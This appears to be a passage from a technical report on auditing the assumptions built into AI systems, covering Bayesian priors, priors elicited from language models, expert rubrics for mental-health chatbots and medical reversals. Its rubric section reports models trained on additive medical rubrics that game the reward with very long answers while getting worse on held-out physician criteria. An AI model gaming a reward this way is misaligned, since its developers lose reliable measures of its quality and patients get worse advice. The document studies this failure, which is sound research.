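In the small trial, then, the recommendation depends on how firmly the believer believes, even if nobody consults the sceptic.

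In the conflict check, however, the chance of 8 or fewer successes in 20 is 3.5% under the believer's prior and 40% under the sceptic's. Doubling the believer's figure to allow for surprises in both directions gives 7%, but Penn's shortcut gives 4.3%, so a 5% cut-off would flag the prior only under Penn's shortcut. The evidence against the believer's theory is strongest in the larger trial, where the shortcut gives about 0.5%, a clear conflict, but the decision in that trial no longer depends on the theory.

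### When a prior needs an audit

A prior needs auditing if replacing it with another that a qualified specialist would defend would change a decision, given the amount of data the system has. If no such replacement would change a decision, the auditor can note any conflict in the assumption register and move on.

For a Beta prior, the analyst can calculate how much data is enough. Take a prior Beta(a, b) whose mean is above the threshold t, and data with a success rate r below it. The posterior mean reaches the threshold when the number of trials is

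n = (a − t(a + b)) / (t − r)

For the believer, this is (14 − 10) / (0.5 − 0.4) = 40. With more than 40 patients and a 40% success rate, the believer and the sceptic agree. At a success rate of 48%, they would need more than 200 patients to agree. A large data set therefore doesn't guarantee agreement when the success rate is close to the threshold.

The n that matters is the number of relevant records. A system with a million patients may have only thirty from a small ethnic group or with a rare disease, and for them the prior may still determine the result. The FDA notes that results also depend more on the prior at an early interim analysis. Its guidance describes a prior that no feasible trial could overturn. If a company used the full results of its adult trials as the prior for a trial in children, the adult data alone would often meet the usual standard for success, whatever the trial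 in children showed. The agency therefore expects companies to discount the adult evidence, and to document every assumption behind a prior and the evidence for it. An industry group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, said that companies could find parts of the guidance too burdensome, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Limiting full documentation to priors that can change a decision would reduce that burden.

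### Priors from language models

Developers without a specialist can now ask a language model for a prior. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, had a model reword one set of instructions into 100 versions, asked for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient under every version, and combined the answers. They used the method with data from home sensors to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia, where each label requires a urine test. The prediction model needed about 15 labels to match the best accuracy of one with an uninformative prior, and reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study.

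An uninformative prior is a weak baseline. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language models' priors with a stronger one, the best of several priors centred on zero, including some whose width the data determine. On 18 data sets chosen by a rule fixed in advance, with 20 observations each, the language model's prior clearly improved predictions on six, made little difference on eight and worsened them on four. The gains ranged from 1.7% to 7.4%, and the losses from 8.8% to 57%. On New York house sales too recent for the model to have seen, the prior cut the error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but the advantage was gone by 100.

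The models predict the direction of an effect better than its size, and they estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Riegler and colleagues found that three models gave the right direction for every variable in the heart disease and concrete data. But for heart disease, all three expressed more confidence in the narrower of the two sets of priors they proposed, and for two of them that set fitted the data worse. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting, and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve this. Widening the intervals according to the models' errors on questions with known answers brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Human experts are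 also overconfident, but less so. Falconer and colleagues cite studies in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value.

Even an overconfident prior can be useful if it is centred near the true value. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, tested six models on 178 statistics and judged the models' priors to be about as informative as five real observations. That is a reasonable amount of information from a few queries, but it would not settle the dispute between the believer and the sceptic.

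Asking an AI model many times may not produce a better prior. *AutoElicit* combines 100 answers, and *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes merging priors from several AI agents, but Zou and Liu found that errors were almost the same across repeated answers, rewordings and models from two companies, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer. Some methods of merging also treat the answers as independent, so 20 of them produce a prior that looks about 4.5 times as precise (the square root of 20) but is just as wrong. An auditor should count any number of such answers as one source.

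The evidence is mixed on whether the models' shared errors come from repeating the majority view in the literature. Zou and Liu trace much of the error to the models reporting how each input relates to the outcome on its own, when the regression needs its effect with the other inputs held fixed. They also set three problems, on pressure in pipes, sinking particles and production costs, whose coefficients appear in no text. The model they tested got the magnitudes wrong, but it got every sign right and gave exactly zero to the irrelevant inputs, which it could not have done by repetition alone. But when they hid the names of the inputs, the models fell back on means at or near zero, so their useful contribution came from associations with the names. Zou and Liu warn that those associations can reflect historical discrimination, and that their own safeguards would rely on a prior that was biased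 in the same direction as the data. Most of their results also come from one small model.

None of these experiments involved a theory that divides specialists. On such a theory, a model will probably lean towards the published consensus, because most of its training text on the subject reflects it, but the consensus is what the auditor wants to check. The sensible course is to treat the model's prior as one camp's opinion and rerun the analysis with a sceptic's prior.

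### Does learning from data remove the problem?

Some researchers would say that developers should stop building theories into AI systems. Sutton (2019) argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that 70 years of AI research support this view. He wrote that building in knowledge of a field helps for a while and then holds progress back, until a rival approach wins by applying more computation to search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

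AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is an even clearer case because it did not need centuries of expert theory about how to play Go well. An earlier version had studied human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, played against itself for three days, and then beat that version by 100 games to 0.

But its designers had two advantages that few other developers have. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, so the program could play as many games as its computers allowed. The rules also define who won, so every game had an undisputed label. Developers of medical systems can't generate unlimited patient cases, and specialists disagree about which patients got better.

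Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but expects growing computation to overtake it. Where data are scarce, the advantage of built-in knowledge can last indefinitely. Falconer and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. The company has no failures to learn from, and after the first one it would probably change the system, making the old estimate obsolete. More computation does not supply the missing data, so the company has to rely on somebody's theory.

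By 2026, general-purpose models can translate, write software and interpret images, tasks for which developers used to build separate systems. Zou and Liu's results are a small example of this change. One general model gave useful starting values for concrete, house prices and pipe flow without anyone programming in a theory of each. But the theories still came from people, through the text the company trained the model on. Zou and Liu also tested TabPFN, a general model for small tables of data. Its makers trained it on artificial tables generated from a prior, so they put their assumptions about what data look like into a simulator instead of the model. With 20 observations, TabPFN's error on three benchmarks was 5% to 10% higher than that of the best method with an explicit prior. On the fourth, its error was less than half as large.

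Beliefs about which inputs matter, how strongly and in what combination lose their influence as records of the outcome accumulate, as the believer's did between 20 patients and 200. This works only if the model can represent the truth. A linear model stays linear however many records it is fitted to, and a prior that gives a value zero probability rules it out regardless of the data, so developers have to use the extra data to replace rigid forms with flexible ones. Claims about cause and effect are more durable, because more records of the same kind may fit two rival causal diagrams equally well.

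More data does not reduce the influence of a theory about what counts as success. Suppose that in the trial with 80 successes in 200, a quarter of the 120 recorded failures were patients who had improved in ways the clinic's questionnaire did not cover. The true success rate is then 110 in 200, or 0.55, and the tool should recommend the programme. The believer and the sceptic have nearly agreed on 0.4, and with 20,000 patients they would agree almost exactly on that wrong figure, because the questionnaire would keep missing the same improvements. Similarly, further training makes a system better at earning its reward but does not correct the theory of success built into that reward.

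## Finding theories in objectives, rubrics and expert ratings

When someone tells a chatbot that they have been drinking too much, there is no record of which reply would help them most. Developers have to decide what counts as a good reply, and on sensitive subjects they often ask specialists. The specialists' opinions reach the language model through written policies, ideal answers, ratings and rubrics. Any of these can reflect one school of thought without anyone noting that other schools disagree.

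### Four routes into the model

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a programme involving more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The company writes "taxonomies", guides that define types of sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies to each. One taxonomy separates healthy use of a chatbot from exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A psychologist who thinks a chatbot can be good company for an isolated person might draw that line elsewhere.

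Clinicians in the programme also wrote ideal answers. The writer has to choose a tone and decide what to say first, so an ideal answer can contain more theory than a policy does. In one published example of the behaviour OpenAI trains for, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Some clinicians would contradict a delusion like this, while others would ask about the fear and leave the belief alone until they knew the person better. Such training examples don't indicate that the writer had a choice.

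In the third route, experts score replies or choose the better of two, and developers use these ratings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how experts would judge a new reply. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The outcome depends on which experts the company hired and how it combined their judgments.

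A rubric is a list of criteria that the developer gives to another language model, called the judge, which checks each reply against them. The best-known collection of rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests models on 5,000 medical conversations using criteria written by physicians. Developers now also use such rubrics as rewards in training.

OpenAI reports that on difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's taxonomies 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it cannot show that the taxonomies are right, just as testing accuracy against a doubtful label cannot show that the label is right.

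### The assumption of a single scale

Most reward models trained on comparisons use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each reply one quality score, r, and states the probability that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The scores have no subscript for the rater, so the formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and disagree only by chance.

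Suppose raters choose a directive reply over an exploratory one 60% of the time. The formula gives the directive reply a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead would be the same whether every rater were slightly unsure or 60% belonged to a school that always prefers direction and 40% to one that never does. In the second case, training that pushes hard for reward can make the chatbot directive almost every time, even though the specialists were split 60–40. If the company had happened to hire raters from the two schools in the opposite proportions, the chatbot would have learned the opposite style.

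If the company records who made each comparison, an auditor can check whether the same people always choose the same style. Without that record, collecting more comparisons will not show which case applies.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested whether experts use a rating scale the same way. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and collected a reply to each message from each of four language models, 360 replies in all. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising with it. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

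The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. An ICC below 0.40 is commonly considered poor.

| Factor | ICC | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
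| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203, worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even if raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders, when one rater consistently scores well below another, as happened here. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2.

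Interviews afterwards suggested why. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C put cultural context first and had the strictest standards overall. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

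The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects. In their figures, scores differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The average was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations, at 0.602, but the six replies that divided the raters most all concerned suicide or self-harm.

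The study is strong evidence that qualified people can disagree badly after training on the same rubric, but weaker evidence of why they disagree. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that of the person. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistently they would score the same reply. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The disagreement therefore extends beyond the three psychiatrists in the study, although the poll does not show that the same three outlooks caused it.

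Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric's wording. A score of 2 for boundaries means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and recommends a professional fits neither description. C may have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the good behaviour. The researchers also interpret C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger, but in their printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C used that scale, C found the replies less dangerous than the other raters did, but also less adequate.

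Jafari and colleagues call the conflict over boundaries "irreducible". Part of it concerns values, such as how much risk a company may take with a vulnerable user, but Rater B's objection to cold replies is a prediction about what users do after receiving them. A developer could test it by randomly assigning users different replies that all three psychiatrists consider safe, then recording who seeks help. Without such data, nobody can weight these experts by measured accuracy.

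### Why other clinicians agreed more

Two other programmes report much higher agreement. OpenAI says its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report an alpha of 0.77 for VERA-MH, an automated safety test they developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. Their clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and language models playing users at different levels of suicide risk.

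| | Three psychiatrists | OpenAI's clinicians | VERA-MH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | Different specialties and orientations | A pool drawn from an international network | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists at one company |
| Material | Single replies, ten kinds of risk | Replies on severe symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance | Whole conversations, suicide risk only |
| Judgment | Score from 1 to 5 on eight factors | Desirable or undesirable | Named category on five dimensions |
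| Agreement | ICC of 0.087 to 0.295 | 71% to 77%, not corrected for chance | Alpha of 0.77, corrected for chance |

Readers cannot rank these results by comparing the numbers, because a percentage includes agreement by chance, which depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of replies. If each calls half the replies desirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and the corrected figure is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If each calls 80% desirable, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and the corrected figure is 0.22. OpenAI does not publish the figures needed for this correction.

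An ICC also depends on how much the replies differ. If all the replies are fairly good, small differences between raters can outweigh the differences between replies and produce a low ICC. The same raters would produce a higher ICC on a set with some excellent and some terrible replies.

Raters' backgrounds can also affect how much they agree. Bentley and colleagues warn that their clinicians' shared employer, with its own culture and risk guidelines, may have inflated agreement. They also trained the clinicians and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. In VERA-MH, pairs of clinicians still chose different categories in 17% of cases, and the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". One reason is that a single item on the form can decide the whole rating.

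The biggest difference is in the rubric. A VERA-MH rater answers questions such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a crisis line. Clinicians from rival schools can agree on whether a reply gives a crisis line. The rubric's writers also settled some disputes in advance. For example, they classified failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Raters A and C disagreed on a similar point, but a clinician who follows the VERA-MH rubric doesn't have to take a position on it.

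High agreement therefore shows that raters applied the rule in the same way, but the rule may still be wrong. The narrow rubric still has an advantage, because an outsider can read the rule and dispute it, whereas nobody outside the study could have guessed why Rater C kept giving 2s. The rule also has more influence once a developer automates it. GPT-4o's ratings of the VERA-MH conversations matched the clinicians' majority verdict with an alpha of 0.81, so it can apply their rule to any number of conversations, including those where other clinicians would object.

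### What happens when developers average

Suppose two clinicians rate three replies to a person in distress. The directive reply tells the person to call a crisis line now, the exploratory reply asks what has been happening, and the bland reply expresses sympathy and suggests talking to a professional.

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Exploratory | 1 | 5 | 3 |
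| Bland | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who trains on average ratings will teach the model to write the bland reply, which is neither clinician's first choice. The averages also make the other two replies look mediocre, at 3 each, though neither clinician thought either one was.

If the developer had asked for comparisons instead of scores, the bland reply would have tied with the other two, because the clinicians disagree about every pair and the Bradley-Terry formula would give all three replies equal scores. If a third clinician joins who agrees with the first, the directive reply wins every comparison by two votes to one, although the bland reply still has the best average, at 4 compared with 3.67 and 2.33. In this case, the choice between scores and comparisons determines whether the developer's system favors a compromise or the reply that most clinicians prefer.

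The compromise is fair if each clinician would willingly send a reply they rated 4, and if nothing known about the person favours one approach. A reply that everyone considers a good second choice is then better than one that half the profession considers harmful.

Averaging the approaches into one bland reply is poor care if they suit different people. Somebody in immediate danger may need a directive reply and somebody who is grieving may need an exploratory one, and the bland reply helps neither. In that case, the model should try to find out which approach the person needs. Averaging also fails when an approach works only if the clinician carries it through. A model isn't following either treatment if it is directive in one message and exploratory in the next because different raters' preferences happened to win each time.

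Averaging ratings can even produce a judgment that no rater made. When two psychiatrists rated a reply for boundaries, Rater A gave it a 4 and Rater C gave it a 2. Their average was 3, which in that rubric means a partial disclaimer and a mildly over-directive tone. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start rating and keeping the scores for each outlook separate. A crisis line could then use the scores that fit its purpose. The choice is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who cannot know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

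### Rubrics that models write by consensus

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to propose 20 to 30 criteria for each of 5,166 questions, most of them medical. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, against 86% to 87% of those from a single model. A small model trained on the consensus rubrics scored 32.7 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 26.0 for the best result using a single model's rubrics.

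The "consensus" here is among language models. In their experiments on priors, Zou and Liu found that different models made nearly the same errors, so three votes may provide little more evidence than one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may share an error, and that requiring unanimity can exclude useful criteria that only one or two models propose. This matters for contested theories because a criterion that distinguishes a minority school is likely to be excluded. The expert check covered only 17 questions and would not reveal these exclusions, since the experts rated the criteria that remained.

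### The rule for adding up criteria

A rubric also needs a rule for turning verdicts into a reward. Most developers add up the points for the criteria a reply meets and divide by the total available. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much this step matters.

For example, a parent might write that their baby has a fever, and a rubric might score the reply on five criteria worth one point each. Three are about urgency (ask the baby's age, list the warning signs, say that a baby under three months needs urgent care) and two are about home care (fluids, how to take a temperature). An alternative rule groups the criteria and awards a group's points only if the reply meets every criterion in that group.

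| Reply | Urgency criteria met | Home care criteria met | Reward by adding | Reward by grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, covers urgency only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Long, omits the need for urgent care | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The same criteria favour the long reply when their scores are added and the short one when they are grouped. Adding the scores builds in the theory that good advice about fluids can make up for a missed emergency. This theory can end up in the reward even if no physician believed it.

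The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics that add up points. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, held out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

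Grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised the second score to 34.9. Asking the judge for one verdict on the whole list raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum length hardly helped (27.1), so long answers were not the main cause. An AI judge produced these scores, but two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal but explains it differently. In the rubrics examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. After a model was trained on medical questions, strong judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original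 on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

The first explanation has better support because it rests on an experiment in which changing only the rule changed the result, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. But grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, so the two explanations could both contribute.

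Grouping criteria is not neutral either. In writing tasks, training on added-up points improved the second kind of score by 16 points, so a gate that makes sense for emergencies may be unnecessary for essays. In mental health, choosing which criteria must be met together raises the psychiatrists' dispute again, because Rater A treated avoiding harm as the most important condition, while Rater B would also have wanted to fail a harmless reply that drives the person away.

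### Weights that backfire

Experts also influence training by stating how bad each kind of error is. If a doctor says that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, developers often multiply the penalty for missed cases by 99 during training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training on equal penalties and then applying the 99-to-1 ratio to the finished model's predictions.

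They trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, five times with each method, and scored both methods by the weighted penalty. Models trained with the weights had an average penalty of 0.805, compared with 0.749 for those adjusted afterwards. Training on the expert's priorities produced a worse result by the expert's own standard. The pattern also held for two sets of everyday photographs and three other chest conditions, though the gain for one of those conditions was only 1.4%.

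The reason is that a weighted model has less to gain from telling patients apart. If a patient's true probability of pneumonia is q, the prediction that minimises the weighted penalty is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

For a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia this gives 0.92, and for one with a 50% chance it gives 0.99. The two predictions are nearly equal, so learning to distinguish the patients reduces the model's training loss only slightly. A model trained with equal penalties has to predict 0.10 and 0.50. The developer can then apply the doctor's ratio by flagging everyone for whom 99q is greater than 1 − q, or everyone with a probability above 1%.

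The result may not carry over to language models, because the experiments used image classifiers and Autor and colleagues note that weighted training might do better where early learning is very easy. Adjusting afterwards also helps when values are disputed, because the ratio remains a single visible number that the developer can change without retraining if another doctor says 20 to 1.

### How far a trained outlook spreads

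Training a model on replies about suicide from one school of thought may also change how it talks about exam stress. Research has found that the effects of training sometimes carry over to other situations and sometimes don't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) worked with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, though the two tasks were quite different. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped.

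Jack Lindsey is more pessimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Neither source concerns schools of therapy, but together they suggest that a clinical outlook taught through explanations may spread further than one taught through scored examples of a single situation. If a cautious outlook spreads, the model may send people to a therapist over ordinary sadness, but if it doesn't, the model may follow one school when a user mentions suicide outright and another when the user only hints at it. An auditor can check for both by asking the model the same questions before and after training, some about milder problems than the training covered and some in vaguer words, and having clinicians compare the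 replies.

### Checking a rubric

An auditor can run most of these checks before any training takes place:

1. Rewrite each criterion as a claim with a "because" in it. "Reminds the user that it is an AI" might become "users should get a reminder because those who forget rely on the chatbot too much". Ask clinicians from different schools which claims they reject, and enter those in the assumption register.
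2. Look for criteria that measure the same thing. The three psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so a sum of the factors would have counted one impression twice.
3. Split any criterion that contains two requirements. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, about a third of the judges' wrongly awarded credits went to replies that met only one of them. The developer can have the judge score the parts separately and still require both for the points.
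4. Add up how much weight rewards including something and how much penalises errors or unwanted material. Even in HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split is roughly 76% to 23%.
5. Edit some existing replies and score them again. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Merely paraphrasing a reply moved the reward by about a point. The auditor can also rewrite one reply in the manner of each school, keeping the facts the same. A consistent gap in the scores identifies the school that the rubric favours.
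6. Recruit several raters from each school, have them score some replies twice, and store their names or codes with the scores. Report agreement for each criterion, within schools and between them. If raters agree within schools but not between them, an overall average is hiding a dispute.
7. After a short trial of training, show old and new replies to clinicians who have never seen the rubric. If the rubric score has risen and clinicians from every school prefer the old replies, the rubric is at fault. If only one school prefers them, the training has probably taken a side.

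## Judging how doubtful an accepted theory is from the record of reversals

An assumption register can easily list dozens of theories, and no auditor has time to investigate them all equally. Specialists accept most of them, so an auditor deciding which to skip needs to know how reliable that acceptance is. Medical researchers have provided some evidence by counting the results of tests on practices that doctors already used. They call it a *reversal* when a better test finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less.

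### Counting reversals

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) made the largest of these counts in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They went through 7,036 articles in the Journal of the American Medical Association and the Lancet (2003 to 2017) and the New England Journal of Medicine (2011 to 2017), and found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of practices that nobody yet used outside research, and another 1,229 in which an established practice did well or the result was unclear. For each of the remaining 415, they looked for a systematic review, which assesses all the studies on a question together, and dropped 19 trials that a review contradicted, which left 396 reversals. The reversed practices include drugs, surgical procedures and fitness trackers. In one trial, people trying to lose weight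 lost less if they had a tracker.

The researchers give the 396 reversals as 13% of all the randomised trials. An auditor needs to exclude the 1,373 trials of new practices, because a trial of a new practice cannot reverse an established one. The 396 reversals are 24% of the remaining 1,644 trials.

An earlier count, *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013), covered one journal from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an existing practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

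| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies of a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 (randomised trials only) |
| Studies that tested an established practice | 363 | 1,644 |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 |
| Reversals as a share of all the studies | 11% | 13% |
| Reversals as a share of tests of established practice | 40% | 24% |

By the first percentage, reversals are slightly more common in the newer count, and by the second they are much rarer. The percentages moved in opposite directions because 54% of the trials in the newer count tested an established practice, compared with 27% of the studies in the older one. Part of that increase may come from how "established" was defined. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even if few did, a definition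 they admit is broad. The drop from 40% to 24% is therefore not good evidence that medicine improved.

### Why neither figure is the chance that an accepted belief is false

When the older count came out, the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2013) wrote that "about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective". The count would support that only if researchers chose practices to test at random, but they are more likely to test the ones that somebody already doubts.

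Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them are useless. Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, so they test half of the useless ones but only a tenth of the other 900, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 trials. Even if every trial gives the right answer, 50 of the 140, or 36%, will be reversals, although only 10% of the practices are useless.

Trials also miss real benefits. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for. At that rate, 18 of the 90 useful practices would fail their trials by chance, and the share of apparent reversals would rise to 68 in 140, or 49%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues partly checked for such errors by searching for systematic reviews. They found reviews that confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, inconclusive reviews for 109, and no review for the other 78. The confirmed reversals alone make up 13% of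 the trials of established practice, which matches the published figure only by coincidence.

Editors at leading journals may well prefer trials that overturn an accepted practice. The word "reversal" can also mislead, since most of the reversed practices did not kill anyone. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one counted as reversed unless it did better, even if both worked.

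These problems all inflate the figure, but another lowers it. Nobody pays for a trial of an undisputed theory, so such theories can't appear in either count, including the false ones that an auditor most wants to find.

Of the accepted medical practices that somebody chose to test, between one in eight and two in five failed, depending on how strictly one counts. That rate is high enough that an auditor shouldn't close an entry in the register just because all the specialists accept the theory, though it doesn't give the probability that a particular theory is false.

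### Peanuts, heartbeats and burn marks

Around 2000, official advice in Britain and the United States was to keep babies at high risk of allergies away from peanuts for their first three years. The theory was that babies might become allergic to foods they ate while their immune systems were immature. Researchers later found that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as in Israel, where babies often eat a peanut snack.

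The LEAP trial, which reported in 2015, tested the advice. Its researchers randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. Among the infants whose skin had shown no reaction to peanut at the start, eating it early cut the risk of peanut allergy at five by 86%, from 13.7% to 1.9%.

In *The 10-year Anniversary of Medical Experts Biggest Flub*, the cardiologist John Mandrola (2025) writes that few established treatments have ever done so badly, and he blames groupthink, hubris, too much faith in plausibility and a reluctance to run trials. His explanation is mostly fair, since the advice came before any trial of it. But the American Academy of Pediatrics had dropped its advice in 2008 for lack of evidence, so at least part of the profession had noticed this problem by the time of the trial. An auditor who compared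 successive versions of the guidelines could have noticed it too.

Ordinary health records would have been less help, because the parents who avoided peanuts most carefully were often those whose babies had the highest risk of allergy. A developer who saw more allergy among the babies who weren't given peanuts would have attributed it to their higher risk rather than to the advice.

Cardiologists made a different kind of mistake. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives. In the late 1980s, researchers tested that belief in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). They first gave each patient a drug. For the main comparison, they took only the patients whose extra beats it suppressed and randomly assigned them to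 that drug or a placebo.

So the treatment had already worked in everyone who took part, by the standard doctors had been using. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. The rate of these deaths was 2.6 times as high on the drugs, which is the difference Mandrola cites.

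A false theory can last for decades without anything resembling a test, as happened in fire investigation. American investigators used to learn that a fine web of cracks in window glass, or a puddle-shaped burn on the floor, meant that somebody had poured petrol. In 1991 prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, wanted to check a murder suspect's account that a fire had started on a sofa. Their experts set light to a sofa in a nearly identical house next door, without petrol. In less than five minutes the room reached flashover, the point at which almost everything in it ignites together, and the fire left the same puddle-shaped burns. The prosecutors dropped the charges. Laboratory work later showed that glass cracks this way when water from a hose cools it suddenly.

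Before that, an investigator who saw the burns would testify to arson, a jury would convict, and the investigator would count the conviction as another confirmed case. Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham in 2004 after testimony of this kind, which several fire scientists have since rejected. A model trained on investigators' verdicts would have learned the same signs and scored well on the verdicts its developers had held back for testing.

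### Warning signs, and how far to trust them

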